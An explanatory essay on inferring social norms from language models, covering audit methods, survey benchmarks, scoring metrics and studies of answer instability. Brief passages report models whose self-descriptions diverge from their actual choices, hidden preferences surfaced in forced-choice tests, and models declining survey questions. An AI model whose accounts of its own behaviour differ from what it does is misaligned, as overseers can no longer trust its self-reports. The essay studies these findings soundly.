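# Do norms inferred from language models accurately describe human social values?

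## Norms, values and what language models learn from text

Large language models are computer programs that learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text and use them to produce new text. People wrote most of what the models learned from, so social scientists and computer scientists have started asking the models questions to find out what a society approves of and values. Researchers can check whether the answers describe real people accurately, and the results so far are mixed. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) report in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* that models estimate average norms in the United States better than most individuals do but represent the differences between societies poorly.

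A researcher might ask a language model how acceptable it is to laugh at a job interview, on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). If the model returns 3.2, the researcher might report that people think laughing at a job interview is rather inappropriate. That may well be right, but the researcher did not survey any people, the question did not specify which people it was about, and the model might have returned 4.1 if asked the same question again.

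In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) paired 37 everyday behaviours, such as laughing, with 15 situations, such as a job interview, and presented all 555 combinations to several models. The prompt told the model to imagine that people from the United States had rated the scenario, and to estimate their average rating. Without that instruction, a reader could interpret the number as an estimate for Americans, an estimate for humanity or the model's own judgment.

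Work of this kind is an audit, a systematic test in which the auditor gives a model inputs and analyses its outputs. Auditors don't need the training text or the model's internal numbers, which is useful because the companies behind the leading models release neither. But auditors see only the model's answers and have to infer what produced them.

### Norms and values

A social norm is a shared expectation about how people should behave in a given situation. Some norms are backed by law, but many are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) gives the examples of how close to stand to someone in conversation and how loudly to talk. The situation is part of the norm, because the same behavior, such as laughing, can be acceptable at a party and inappropriate at a funeral.

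Norms also change over time. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), the main publication from a survey called the Global Study of Everyday Norms, compared ratings from 2023 and 2024 with ratings of the same behaviours about twenty years earlier. Crying had become more acceptable in all 22 societies compared, while flirting had become less acceptable in most of them. A claim about a norm is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a behaviour, a situation, a group and a date. For example, "People think laughing at a job interview is inappropriate" specifies the behaviour and the situation but not the group or the date.

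A value is a general standard, such as equality or loyalty, by which people judge many actions. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022), who developed a theory of ten basic values, writes that a value holds across situations, whereas a norm usually concerns a specific action or setting. Honesty, for example, can matter at work, in sport and among friends. Schwartz adds that people rank their values, and that what they do depends on the trade-off between the values relevant to a choice.

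The Global Study suggests that auditors cannot easily infer a society's norms from a measure of its values. Societies that put concerns such as care and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity rated everyday behaviour as more acceptable overall, especially behaviour that people found vulgar, but they were stricter about behaviour that people found inconsiderate. A model could therefore describe such a society's values correctly and still misjudge how acceptable its members find a specific behaviour, such as laughing in an interview.

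### Doing, approving and expecting others to approve

How people behave, what they approve of and what they expect others to approve of are separate facts, so a survey has to measure each one separately. For example, candidates may often laugh at interviews and interviewers may not mind, yet everyone may believe that everyone else minds. The Global Study covered the first two by collecting separate ratings of how common a behaviour is and how appropriate it is.

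People often approve of things they don't do. *Behavioral contagion on social media* gives the example of organ donation, which many people consider noble, though far fewer register as donors. A less obvious gap is between what people approve of and what they expect of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) cites a 1972 study in which all the landlords were willing to rent to an unmarried couple but guessed that only half of other landlords would. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and it can occur across a whole country. In the national survey behind *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, respondents guessed on average that 43 percent of Americans worried about climate change, when 66 percent did.

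Such mistakes matter because people act on them. A 1969 study, another of the encyclopedia's examples, found that discrimination depended mainly on what people believed society wanted of them and less on their own convictions.

A model's training text mixes stories about what candidates did, complaints about it, and advice columns warning what interviewers will think. We can't tell from the 3.2 alone which of these it reflects. Human ratings have some of the same ambiguity. Strimling and colleagues argue that someone who rates a behaviour's appropriateness is mostly reporting how they perceive a shared standard, and only secondarily a personal preference. If so, an average rating is an average of guesses about the norm, and the landlord example shows that such guesses can all err in the same direction.

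### From text to an answer

Training a language model starts with predicting text. Developers split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that the human author actually wrote. It repeats this step across trillions of tokens.

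Knowing social norms helps a language model predict the next word in a text, even though the training procedure doesn't explicitly mention them. Suppose a story contains the words "She burst out laughing halfway through the interview and knew at once that she had". A model that gives a high probability to "blown" or "ruined" has learned something about how people are expected to behave in interviews. It learns such things from people's writing, in proportion to how much of each person's writing the developers collected. People who write a lot online therefore have more influence than they would in a sample that counts each person once, and topics that people like to write about also get more weight.

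Post-training follows a model's initial learning from text and shapes how it answers users. Before this stage, a model only continues the text it receives, so it may follow a survey question with more survey questions. Developers therefore train it further on example conversations and on judgements by people or other models about which of two answers is better. The resulting model answers questions, but it may also decline some, add caveats, or lean towards the sort of answer the judges preferred.

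This makes auditing harder, because the answer about job interviews now reflects both the people who wrote the text and those who decided what a good answer looks like, and the two influences are difficult to separate from outside. Strimling and colleagues noticed, for instance, that Claude Sonnet 4's ratings clustered at a few values, such as 3.25, 6.75 and 7.85. They suspected that its training was the cause, but had too little information about that training to find out.

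The 4.1 on the second attempt still needs explaining. When a model answers, it again assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software usually picks one by a random draw, called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks less likely tokens. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model gives the ratings 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. At a temperature of 1, the software draws them at those rates. At 0.5, the rates become roughly 78, 20 and 2 percent, so repeated answers agree more often, though still not always. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, so more random draws can affect the result.

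Because a model's answers can vary between runs, researchers usually ask the same question several times. Strimling and colleagues put each scenario to GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, five times at a temperature of 0.5 and averaged the results. (GPT-5's interface did not let them set a temperature.) Averaging makes the estimate more stable, but the five answers can't be treated as coming from five respondents. Their spread reflects how the model distributed its probabilities over tokens, and there is no particular reason to expect it to match the spread of opinion among people. Averaging also doesn't help once a model is no longer available, and OpenAI retired GPT-4.5 in the summer of 2025, a few months after the researchers had used it.

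### Early evidence that text carries norms

The idea that attitudes can be recovered from ordinary text is older than today's chatbots. A well-known demonstration is *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017). It used word embeddings, a simpler technique that represents each word as a point in a space of about 300 dimensions, so that words that appear in similar contexts end up close together.

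Their test came from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words under time pressure, and they are quicker when they have to label flowers as pleasant and insects as unpleasant than when they have to do the reverse. The researchers replaced reaction time with closeness in the space. For any word *w*, they computed

*s*(*w*) = average similarity of *w* to a list of pleasant words − average similarity of *w* to a list of unpleasant words,

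where similarity is the cosine of the angle between two words' vectors. A positive score means that *w* sits nearer the pleasant words.

In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, the draft that preceded the published article, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) applied this to embeddings built from 840 billion tokens of web text. Flowers scored as more pleasant than insects, with an effect size of 1.50 out of a maximum of 2, and European American names scored as more pleasant than African American names, with an effect size of 1.41. When lists of female and male words replaced the lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, the scores of 50 occupations correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those jobs.

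The occupation results are a success for the method, but they also show its limits. If "nurse" sits close to "woman" in a body of text, that may only reflect who works as a nurse, and it is not evidence that people think nurses ought to be women. The same calculation picked up a harmless preference, a prejudice and a labour statistic, and the scores do not distinguish between them. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also acknowledged that their method has no test subjects, and cautioned that web text does not represent any one population. The method produces something like an average over everyone who wrote the text, and does not show how much those writers differ.

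Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues (2019), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, moved from stereotypes to right and wrong. They used sentence embeddings, which place whole sentences in a space in much the same way. They inserted a verb into ten question templates, such as "Should I …?" and "Is it okay to …?", and measured whether each question lay closer to a "yes" answer or to a "no" answer:

bias = cosine(yes, question) − cosine(no, question).

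Each verb's moral score was its average over the templates. They tested this on 100 verbs, the 50 most positive and the 50 most negative according to the older word-association method. "Smile" scored 0.35 and "murder" −0.52. Across all 100 verbs, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.73.

This is weaker evidence about norms than it looks. Picking verbs from the two extremes tends to push a correlation up. The 50 positive verbs averaged almost exactly zero, so scores are meaningful only relative to each other. "Harm", "slander" and even "rot" scored worse than "murder", which suggests that the method measured how unpleasant a word is at least as much as how wrong people find the act. More importantly, the researchers checked their results against word associations and a dictionary of positive and negative words, but did not ask anyone what they found acceptable. They concluded that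 text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints" of moral choices. "Recoverable" seems fair, but they had not measured accuracy against people's judgements.

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2022) examined the question in newer, larger models in *Large pre-trained language models contain human-like biases*. More recently, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code* that because models absorb tacit norms and stereotypes from human text, researchers should use them to bring those norms into the open for criticism. The premise that models absorb these norms has decent support, but only data from people can establish how accurately models reproduce them and whose norms they are.

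### The human yardsticks

Audits can draw those data from several established sources. Since 1981, the World Values Survey has asked national samples in many countries about religion, family, politics and contested moral issues such as divorce and abortion. The Pew Research Center surveys the public in the United States and abroad on social and political questions. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks people how much considerations such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity matter to their judgements of right and wrong. The Global Study of Everyday Norms asked 25,422 people in 90 societies, more than half of them students, to rate 150 combinations of 15 everyday behaviours and 10 situations, such as laughing at a job interview.

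## Deciding what the audit is supposed to show

Before comparing a model's answers with one of these surveys, an auditor has to decide what the answers are about, which depends on the questions asked.

### Three ways to infer a norm

An own-answer reading is an inference from what a model says when an auditor asks for its own view without naming a population. A population estimate is a model's answer when the auditor asks how a named group of people would respond on average. An implicit reading is an inference from a model's decisions or free text when nobody has asked it about norms.

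An auditor could put laughing at a job interview through all three. Suppose the auditor asks how appropriate it is and the model answers 5, then asks what average rating Americans would give and gets 3.2. Next, the auditor shows the model pairs of interview transcripts that differ only in whether the candidate laughs, and asks whom to hire. It picks the laughing candidate 60 percent of the time. (These are made-up numbers.)

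The three results are compatible. A person can have no strong view about laughter, believe that most people disapprove of it, and still like the cheerful candidate. A model could produce the same results without having any opinions, because the three prompts are different tasks and nothing in its training forces the results to agree.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models scenarios in which someone witnesses a fraud, a burglary or an assault, and varied how well the witness knows the culprit. The researchers asked "Is it right to report it?", "Do people report it?" and "Do you report it?", using 432 prompts for each question. In more than 90 percent of cases, the models answered that reporting was right, and they answered that they would report about as often, but they predicted that people would report only about half the time. When the burglar was the witness's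 best friend, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting was right because the crime was serious, but that loyalty stops people from doing it.

These questions don't exactly match the three readings. The answer to "Do you report it?" is a stated decision, so it is still an own-answer reading. For an implicit reading, the auditor might let a model handle company email that contains evidence of fraud and see what the model does. "Do people report it?" resembles a population estimate but doesn't specify a population. It also switches from what is right to what people do, so the drop from 90 to 50 percent reflects two changes. An auditor who wants to isolate the effect of the reading should ask about the same norm each time.

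The evidence so far suggests that auditors should measure a language model's stated and revealed preferences separately. Economists have long distinguished the two, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), 24 models rated their own altruism at 5.65 out of 7 on average and chose the altruistic option in 65.6 percent of forced choices. The two measures correlated at 0.36 across models, which could be chance with only 24 models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.04 between models' direct descriptions of their own behaviour and what they did.

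A model's own answer, the one it gives when no society is named, is not a description of Americans either. Eriksson and colleagues had four models rate 150 scenarios without naming a society, then compared the ratings with each model's estimates for 90 named societies. The estimate for the United States was the closest match for three models and the second closest for the fourth. But when the researchers compared the same ratings with the survey data, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th.

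### Naming the population, the date and the kind of norm

Only a population estimate specifies a population. With the other two readings, the auditor has to supply one and defend the choice. Even when asked for a population estimate, a model may not answer about the specified population. GPT-5 declined 195 of the roughly 83,000 requests that Eriksson and colleagues sent it. When a refusal included a number, the researchers excluded that number because the model had replaced the question about a particular society with a general one.

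Specifying the right group makes a claim checkable, but it doesn't supply information the model lacks. Students made up 70 percent of the average national sample in the Global Study, so the researchers replaced "people" with "university students" in the prompt. GPT-5's estimates changed noticeably, but their average cross-cultural correlation, which measures how closely a model's ratings of one behaviour follow survey ratings across societies, rose only from 0.28 to 0.30.

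The researchers also asked the models to estimate ratings from twenty years earlier, and compared the change that each model's answers implied with the change between two surveys. For GPT-5, the correlation across 120 scenarios was 0.24. It fell to −0.08 without the ten scenarios about listening to music on headphones, where the shift is obvious. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, at 0.46 and 0.35. A model will give a number for 2003, but an auditor has little reason to rely on it without data from that time.

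The auditor also has to say which kind of norm the claim concerns. Psychologists call what people approve of an injunctive norm and what people typically do a descriptive norm. The human data must be of the same kind as the claim, and this is easy to get wrong. In a pilot for the whistleblowing study, the researchers compared the models' predictions of what people do with the judgements of four annotators on 80 cases, and found rank correlations above 0.90. By their description, though, the annotators decided whether a witness *should* report each case. Close agreement with those judgements can't tell us whether the models predict conduct, and the researchers acknowledge that their study doesn't establish this. (Neither kind of norm settles how a developer ought to train a model to behave, which is a separate decision.)

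### Four things an inference can get right or wrong

If the estimate for laughing at an interview and the survey average are both 3.2, the audit has confirmed the average but not the spread of opinion. An average of 3 can come from a population with a shared expectation, where everyone answers 3, or from one in dispute, where half answer 0 and half answer 6. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, found relatively low agreement among people even on scenarios within the same country, and concluded that a single national label doesn't capture such judgements.

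A model can do well in every group and still miss the differences between groups. Suppose people in one country rate shouting at an interview 0.5 and talking 8, and people in another rate them 1 and 7.5. A model that answers 0.75 and 7.75 for both countries is off by only a quarter of a point on each rating, and its ratings follow the survey closely within each country, but they show no difference between the two. This can happen whenever ratings vary far more between behaviours than between societies.

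Finally, an audit could check the links between answers to different questions. For example, the people who object to laughter at interviews may be those who think it shows disrespect. A researcher who wants to explain a norm, or to guess what would change it, needs to know these links and can't learn them from even correct averages.

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, give evidence on all four from a single case. They used two existing surveys, with 125 and 742 respondents, about a physician who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services that patients never received. The physician either keeps quiet or tells the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models answered the same questions as synthetic respondents, which means they were prompted to answer as people of a stated age, gender and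 student status.

The models' average ratings of the physician's character looked accurate. In the smaller survey's version of the story, they correlated with the human averages at 0.90 to 0.95, although each correlation rests on only four data points. Their average ratings of motives were less accurate. People saw no more desire to help others in a physician who spoke up than in one who kept quiet, but every model rated that desire higher in the physician who spoke up, by 0.65 to 3.52 points on a six-point scale.

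The models did poorly on the other three aspects too, though an auditor who stopped at the character ratings would have reported a success. Between 45 and 71 percent of each model's answers gave the top mark to all three questions about duty, so the models' answers bunched at the top of the scale more than people's did. The larger human sample, which had heard about the events second-hand, rated duty 0.34 points lower than the smaller one, but the models' ratings for the two versions differed by less than 0.1. The human samples also differed in age and recruitment, so we don't know what caused the gap between them. People who suspected the physician of wanting to harm a colleague also thought less of the physician's character, but this link was weaker in four of the five models.

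### From society to the audit answer

A norm passes from society into written text, then into the trained model, the post-trained model, and finally the answer the auditor sees. Errors can enter at every step.

People don't write down everything they expect of each other, and some people write far more than others. Norms that nobody breaks may rarely be mentioned in writing. One of GPT-4.5's largest errors in the study by Strimling and colleagues was on reading in church, which it rated 2.73 and Americans rated 6.43. Churchgoers read from hymn books and Bibles every week, but few would bother to write that this is acceptable. They would be more likely to write about someone reading a novel during the sermon. This is only a guess at the cause of the error, but it shows the kind of gap an audit can look for.

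What a model learns from text depends on which documents and languages its developers include and on the statistical method they use. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi explain that a model trained to do well on average gives up accuracy in rare situations to gain it in common ones. The model is therefore less accurate for small groups and people who appear less often in the text, and it may give no sign when a case is unfamiliar.

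Post-training then adds the preferences of developers and raters. A model that has learned to give good advice may say what people should do when the auditor wants to know what they think or do. The whistleblowing study compared versions of OLMo, an openly available model, and its results suggest that post-training contributes to this tendency.

At the last step, some differences in the auditor's wording affect the results much more than others. Every prompt in the main data collection by Eriksson and colleagues accidentally ran two words together, as in "ofargue at a party", but correcting the error in a subset barely changed the results. By contrast, *Mind the Gap* (2026) shows that a neutral option can change a conclusion. When models could answer neutrally to abstract questions about values, their stated rankings matched their forced choices in concrete scenarios much better. When they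 could also answer neutrally in the scenarios, many consistently did, and the match fell to around zero or below.

A wrong final answer doesn't show which step failed, and errors that cancel out may contribute to a right one. Surveys have their own distortions, such as samples with many students, but they avoid most of these steps by asking people directly.

### Models as cultural technologies

With so much room for distortion, an auditor needs some reason to treat a model's output as evidence about people. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues offer one in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025). They argue that we should see large models less as intelligent agents than as a technology like writing, print, markets or bureaucracies, which lets people use information that others have accumulated. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter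 is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants. Shalizi (2025), one of the four authors, calls such models "a new form of information retrieval".

Applied to an audit, the argument is that people's writing reflects their norms and a model summarises that writing, so the model's answers carry information about the norms. This is plausible, though limited, and it doesn't depend on whether models are also agents. It also implies that models should be least accurate in situations that are rare in their training data, as Farrell and colleagues expect. An auditor can reasonably hope for a more accurate answer about job interviews in the United States than about restaurants in Benin.

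But the argument can't show that any particular answer is right. Farrell and colleagues describe models as lossy summaries, and their comparisons show what a summary can leave out. Market prices carry a great deal of information about an economy but may still omit the harm from carbon emissions. Before 2008, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the instability building up in housing. GPT-4.5's mistaken estimate for reading in church came from human writing, just as its accurate estimates did, so an estimate's origin doesn't show whether it is right. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* reports that different models make similar errors, so asking more of them doesn't help much.

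Bao and colleagues rely a good deal on this argument. They asked a model what makes a scientific paper strong, and it mostly named qualities such as theoretical rigour. They then gave it pairs of conference papers in which reviewers had scored one clearly higher, and had it propose explanations for the difference and test them on 5,000 pairs. Explanations about storytelling and about how a paper places itself in its field became more prominent. The five that grew most in prominence made up 61 percent of the model's revised explanations but only 21 percent of what reviewers mentioned in their comments. The researchers infer that reviewers reward storytelling without saying so.

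The scores are real human judgements, so this evidence is stronger than the model's answers alone. However, the model judged from summaries and was less confident about rigour than about presentation. Well-told papers may also be more rigorous in ways that reviewers can detect and the model can't. Inferring the reviewers' motives from the model's explanations assumes that the two match, which is what an audit is supposed to test.

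The argument may also weaken with time. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) notes that AI produces more and more content, which feeds back into culture. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes the same model as both an instrument for reading culture and "a new actor rewriting it". If people write with the help of models, later models will learn partly from earlier models' answers.

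### Writing the claim down

An auditor can avoid most of these confusions by filling in one sentence before reporting anything:

> We infer from [model version]'s [own answers, population estimate, or decisions and text] in [month and year] that [population] in [year] [approve of, do, or expect others to approve of] [behaviour] in [situation]. The inferred [average, spread, group difference or link] is [result and scale]. [Human data and date] gave [result].

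With an estimate from Strimling and colleagues, it might read:

We infer from GPT-4.5's May 2025 population estimate that people in the United States in 2025 approve of drinking water at a job interview, rating its appropriateness 7.85 on average on a scale from 0 to 9. A survey in January 2023 found an average of 5.39.

The prompt didn't mention a year, so "in 2025" is the auditor's assumption. The claim is well formed, and it is also wrong by almost two and a half points, which a reader can see at once. Here is the same result in a badly formed claim:

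> AI shows that people think it's fine to drink water at a job interview.

This leaves out the model, the question, the population, the date and the scale, so a reader has no way to discover the error.

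## Asking survey questions and checking that the answers are stable

The most common way to infer norms from a language model is to give it a questionnaire that survey researchers wrote for people. Experts have worked on the wording, and each question comes with human answers for comparison. But reversing the order of the options or adding a neutral one may change the model's answer, sometimes by more than the typical difference between countries.

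### From a questionnaire to a score

Most later work follows the approach of Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They turned 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew polls into a dataset called OpinionQA and compared nine models' answers with those of the American public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats and people aged 65 or over. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, did the same across countries with GlobalOpinionQA, which contains 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey.

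An auditor starts by choosing survey questions that match the claim being tested. GlobalOpinionQA includes a question on whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, and the answers are evidence about what people approve of. It also includes questions on whether men make better business executives than women and whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. These measure a belief and a priority, so an audit of social norms should leave them out or report them separately.

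Survey questions usually need some rewriting before they are given to models, which tend to decline questions that assume they have a personal life. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, replaced "your life" with "human life" in questions from the World Values Survey and dropped those about income, health and personal experience. These changes probably reduced refusals, but the human answers used for comparison still come from people who were thinking about their own lives.

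The auditor then has to decide how to read an answer. Santurkar and colleagues labelled the options A, B, C and so on, looked up the model's probability for each letter as the next token, and rescaled the letters' probabilities to add up to one. A single request therefore produces a distribution of answers. The method needs access to those probabilities, which companies often restrict, and it doesn't suit models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

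The alternative is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. This works with any model, but it takes many requests. Libovický found that one common score stabilized after about 100 samples and another after several hundred, whereas most earlier studies had used between one and ten. Some auditors instead set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most probable token. That gives a repeatable answer but discards the rest of the distribution.

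Auditors need to report refusals separately from other answers. Santurkar and colleagues compared refusal rates on their own and left "refused" out of the main score, since it has no place on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all". An auditor who drops refusals without reporting them may end up describing only the uncontroversial questions.

Finally, the auditor decides whom the prompt should mention. Durmus and colleagues tried three versions of the prompt with a model from the AI company Anthropic. When they asked the questions as written, the answers most resembled those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When they translated the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish, the answers didn't most resemble those of people who speak these languages. Asking how someone from a named country would respond made the answers more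 like those of people there, though not always in a way that they would recognise.

### Scoring the difference

Suppose an auditor asks how appropriate it is to laugh at a job interview and gets these (invented) results:

| Answer | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Very appropriate | 10% | 0% |
| 2. Somewhat appropriate | 20% | 10% |
| 3. Somewhat inappropriate | 40% | 80% |
| 4. Very inappropriate | 30% | 10% |
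| Average | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.94 | 0.45 |

The average answers from people and the model are nearly equal, but people's answers have twice the standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from their average. Whether this counts as a good match depends on which score is used.

The **mean squared difference** compares only averages, so it does not measure the missing disagreement. The auditor rescales the answers to a range from 0 to 1, subtracts one average from the other, squares the result, and takes the mean over all the questions. Here the rescaled averages are 0.633 and 0.667, so this question's squared difference is only 0.001.

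The **Kullback-Leibler divergence** compares the whole distributions. For distributions *P* and *Q* over the options *i*, it is

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*i*) · ln(*P*(*i*) / *Q*(*i*)).

It equals zero when the two are identical and grows as they diverge, but it isn't symmetric. With the model as *P* and people as *Q*, the example gives 0.38. The other way round it is infinite, because a tenth of people chose "very appropriate" and the model never did. A model that answers only ten times will often miss a rare option by chance, which is one reason why this score needs so many samples. (Durmus and colleagues used a relative of it, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and so is always finite.)

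The Kullback-Leibler divergence also ignores the order of the options. Santurkar and colleagues give the example of a question that everyone answers with "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" would get the same score as one that always answers "not at all", although the first is closer to people's answer.

They therefore used the **Wasserstein distance**, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. To turn the model's answers about laughing into people's, we can move 20 percent of them one step from option 3 to option 4, 10 percent one step from 3 to 2, and 10 percent two steps from 3 to 1. The total is 0.2 + 0.1 + (2 × 0.1) = 0.5 scale points.

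OpinionQA converts this distance into an agreement score by dividing it by the largest possible distance, here three points, and subtracting the result from one. The example scores 0.83 even though the model misses half of the disagreement, and that equals the highest score in the published comparisons by income and political ideology. Such scores are only meaningful when compared with a human benchmark. Santurkar and colleagues found that each of their 60 groups agreed with the general public more closely than any of the nine models did. The model with the least varied answers, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single option.

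### The first warnings

These scores are meaningful only if the answers depend on the question rather than its layout. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested this by giving 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The models tended to choose whichever answer was labeled A. After averaging over different orders of the options, the answers of models without post-training were spread almost evenly, whatever the question. Post-trained models varied more, but even GPT-4, which came closest to the census data, was nearer to an even spread than to the real answers on 19 of the 25 questions.

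This matters for any claim about whose views a model reflects, because a model that answers at random will look most like whichever group is most evenly divided. The researchers found the same pattern in the surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, which may partly explain why models had seemed closest to moderates and people on low incomes.

The census questions are a slightly unfair test because they ask about things a model doesn't have, such as a sex and health insurance. The Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 political and moral propositions with no neutral option, doesn't have this problem. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that 10 of 12 earlier studies using the quiz had instructed models to pick one of its four answers. Without that instruction, four of the ten models they tested never picked one, and even the model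 that did so most often failed to about a quarter of the time. Most of the replies that didn't pick an answer included a statement that an AI has no opinions, and many gave arguments for both sides.

With the instruction back in place, small changes in wording made a large difference. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 propositions. Switching between two phrasings moved its overall position on the quiz by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

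Röttger and colleagues also asked for short pieces of writing, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance. On 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the quiz format but mostly disagreed in its own prose. It never switched from disagreement to agreement. The researchers recommend local claims about a model's values in one kind of use over global claims about its values in general. Newer models show a similar gap. In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) gave 17 models questionnaires about authoritarian attitudes. All of them showed substantial agreement with those attitudes, but much less in their responses to realistic writing requests.

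### Khan and colleagues' three tests

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report the most thorough test of survey-style audits so far. They tested five leading models of the time: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They asked whether the models' answers are stable, whether agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others, and whether a prompt can steer a model towards a particular culture.

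To test stability, the researchers took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that people in 15 countries had answered on four-point scales, and varied the format without changing what the questions meant. One version of a question about religion ran from "1 = Very important" to "4 = Not at all important", and another ran the opposite way. The researchers also varied whether the model had to reply with a number or the option's text.

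The shifts caused by the format were often larger than the standard deviation of the differences between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a third of a step on a four-point question. An auditor could therefore conclude from one format that a model resembles Germans more than Nigerians, and reach a different conclusion after reversing the list.

The yardstick suits audits that compare countries, but it doesn't show that models are less stable than people. People's answers also depend somewhat on the order of options, and the researchers didn't measure how much people's answers to the same questions shift.

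They then tried a task that didn't mention values. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models gave a preference within each pair. There were 600 pairs, 100 for each of six dimensions that the psychologist Geert Hofstede used to describe national cultures. Stable cultural preferences should stay the same when the auditor changes how the ratings are collected.

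The answers often weren't stable. Requiring two or three sentences of reasoning before the rating had an effect of 0.77 (on a scale from −1 to 1) on the preference between long-term and short-term orientation. Switching between four-, five- and six-point rating scales had much smaller effects, all below 0.09. None of the changes had much effect on preferences about hierarchy (which Hofstede calls power distance).

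The researchers also cast the model as a hiring manager, a career coach or a job applicant, and treated the resulting shifts as instability. This evidence is less convincing because only the hiring manager's prompt mentioned working for "an organization focused on improvement and progress", and such an employer might reasonably prefer a candidate who thinks long-term.

The extrapolation test used a 24-question survey based on Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. The researchers had the models answer as people from 65 countries, grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, and checked whether scores on fewer dimensions produced the same groups. With one or two dimensions, the match was close to chance in both the models' answers and the human data. This is a good reason not to infer a whole culture from a few questions, but it isn't evidence of a defect specific to models.

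In the steering test, the prompt told each model to imagine being a person from a given country and to answer as a typical person there would. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the answers from different countries were from each other. An automated search for a better prompt, which could include example questions with their human answers, reduced this to 1.94. Even then, people in another country would, on average, have been a better guide to a country's answers than the models were.

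Part of that gap probably arises because GlobalOpinionQA holds results for whole countries, whereas the model had to give one answer per question. A single Brazilian's answers would also be some distance from the Brazilian average, and averages for different countries tend to be close together near the middle of the scale. The test shows that one imitated person is a poor substitute for a national average, but it doesn't measure how well the models would have estimated that average if the prompt had asked for it.

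### What happens when a model can't be indifferent

Khan and colleagues also used a neutral option to re-examine a widely discussed result. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always chose A would count as undecided. From many such choices, they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number representing how strongly the model favours it.

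When the outcomes were numbers of lives saved in different countries, the utilities implied that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues interpreted this as a deep bias that does not appear in direct conversation, where the same model may deny preferring one nationality to another.

Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare saving one person from one country with saving one person from another, for every pair of 11 countries in the original analysis. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, much as before. But when given a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option every time.

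This seriously weakens the claim that the model ranks nationalities. A person who has to choose between two identical cups will pick one, and we wouldn't conclude that they value it more. But the retest isn't conclusive, because it covered a single model and always compared one life with one life, and the researchers averaged ratings instead of recalculating the exchange rates. A model that merely broke ties would pick the larger number whenever the numbers differed, which wouldn't produce a rate of ten to one. The model may also have learned to give the neutral answer in post-training because raters liked it. And if a system that has to rank patients or sort applications has no neutral option, its tie-breaking habits would affect real people.

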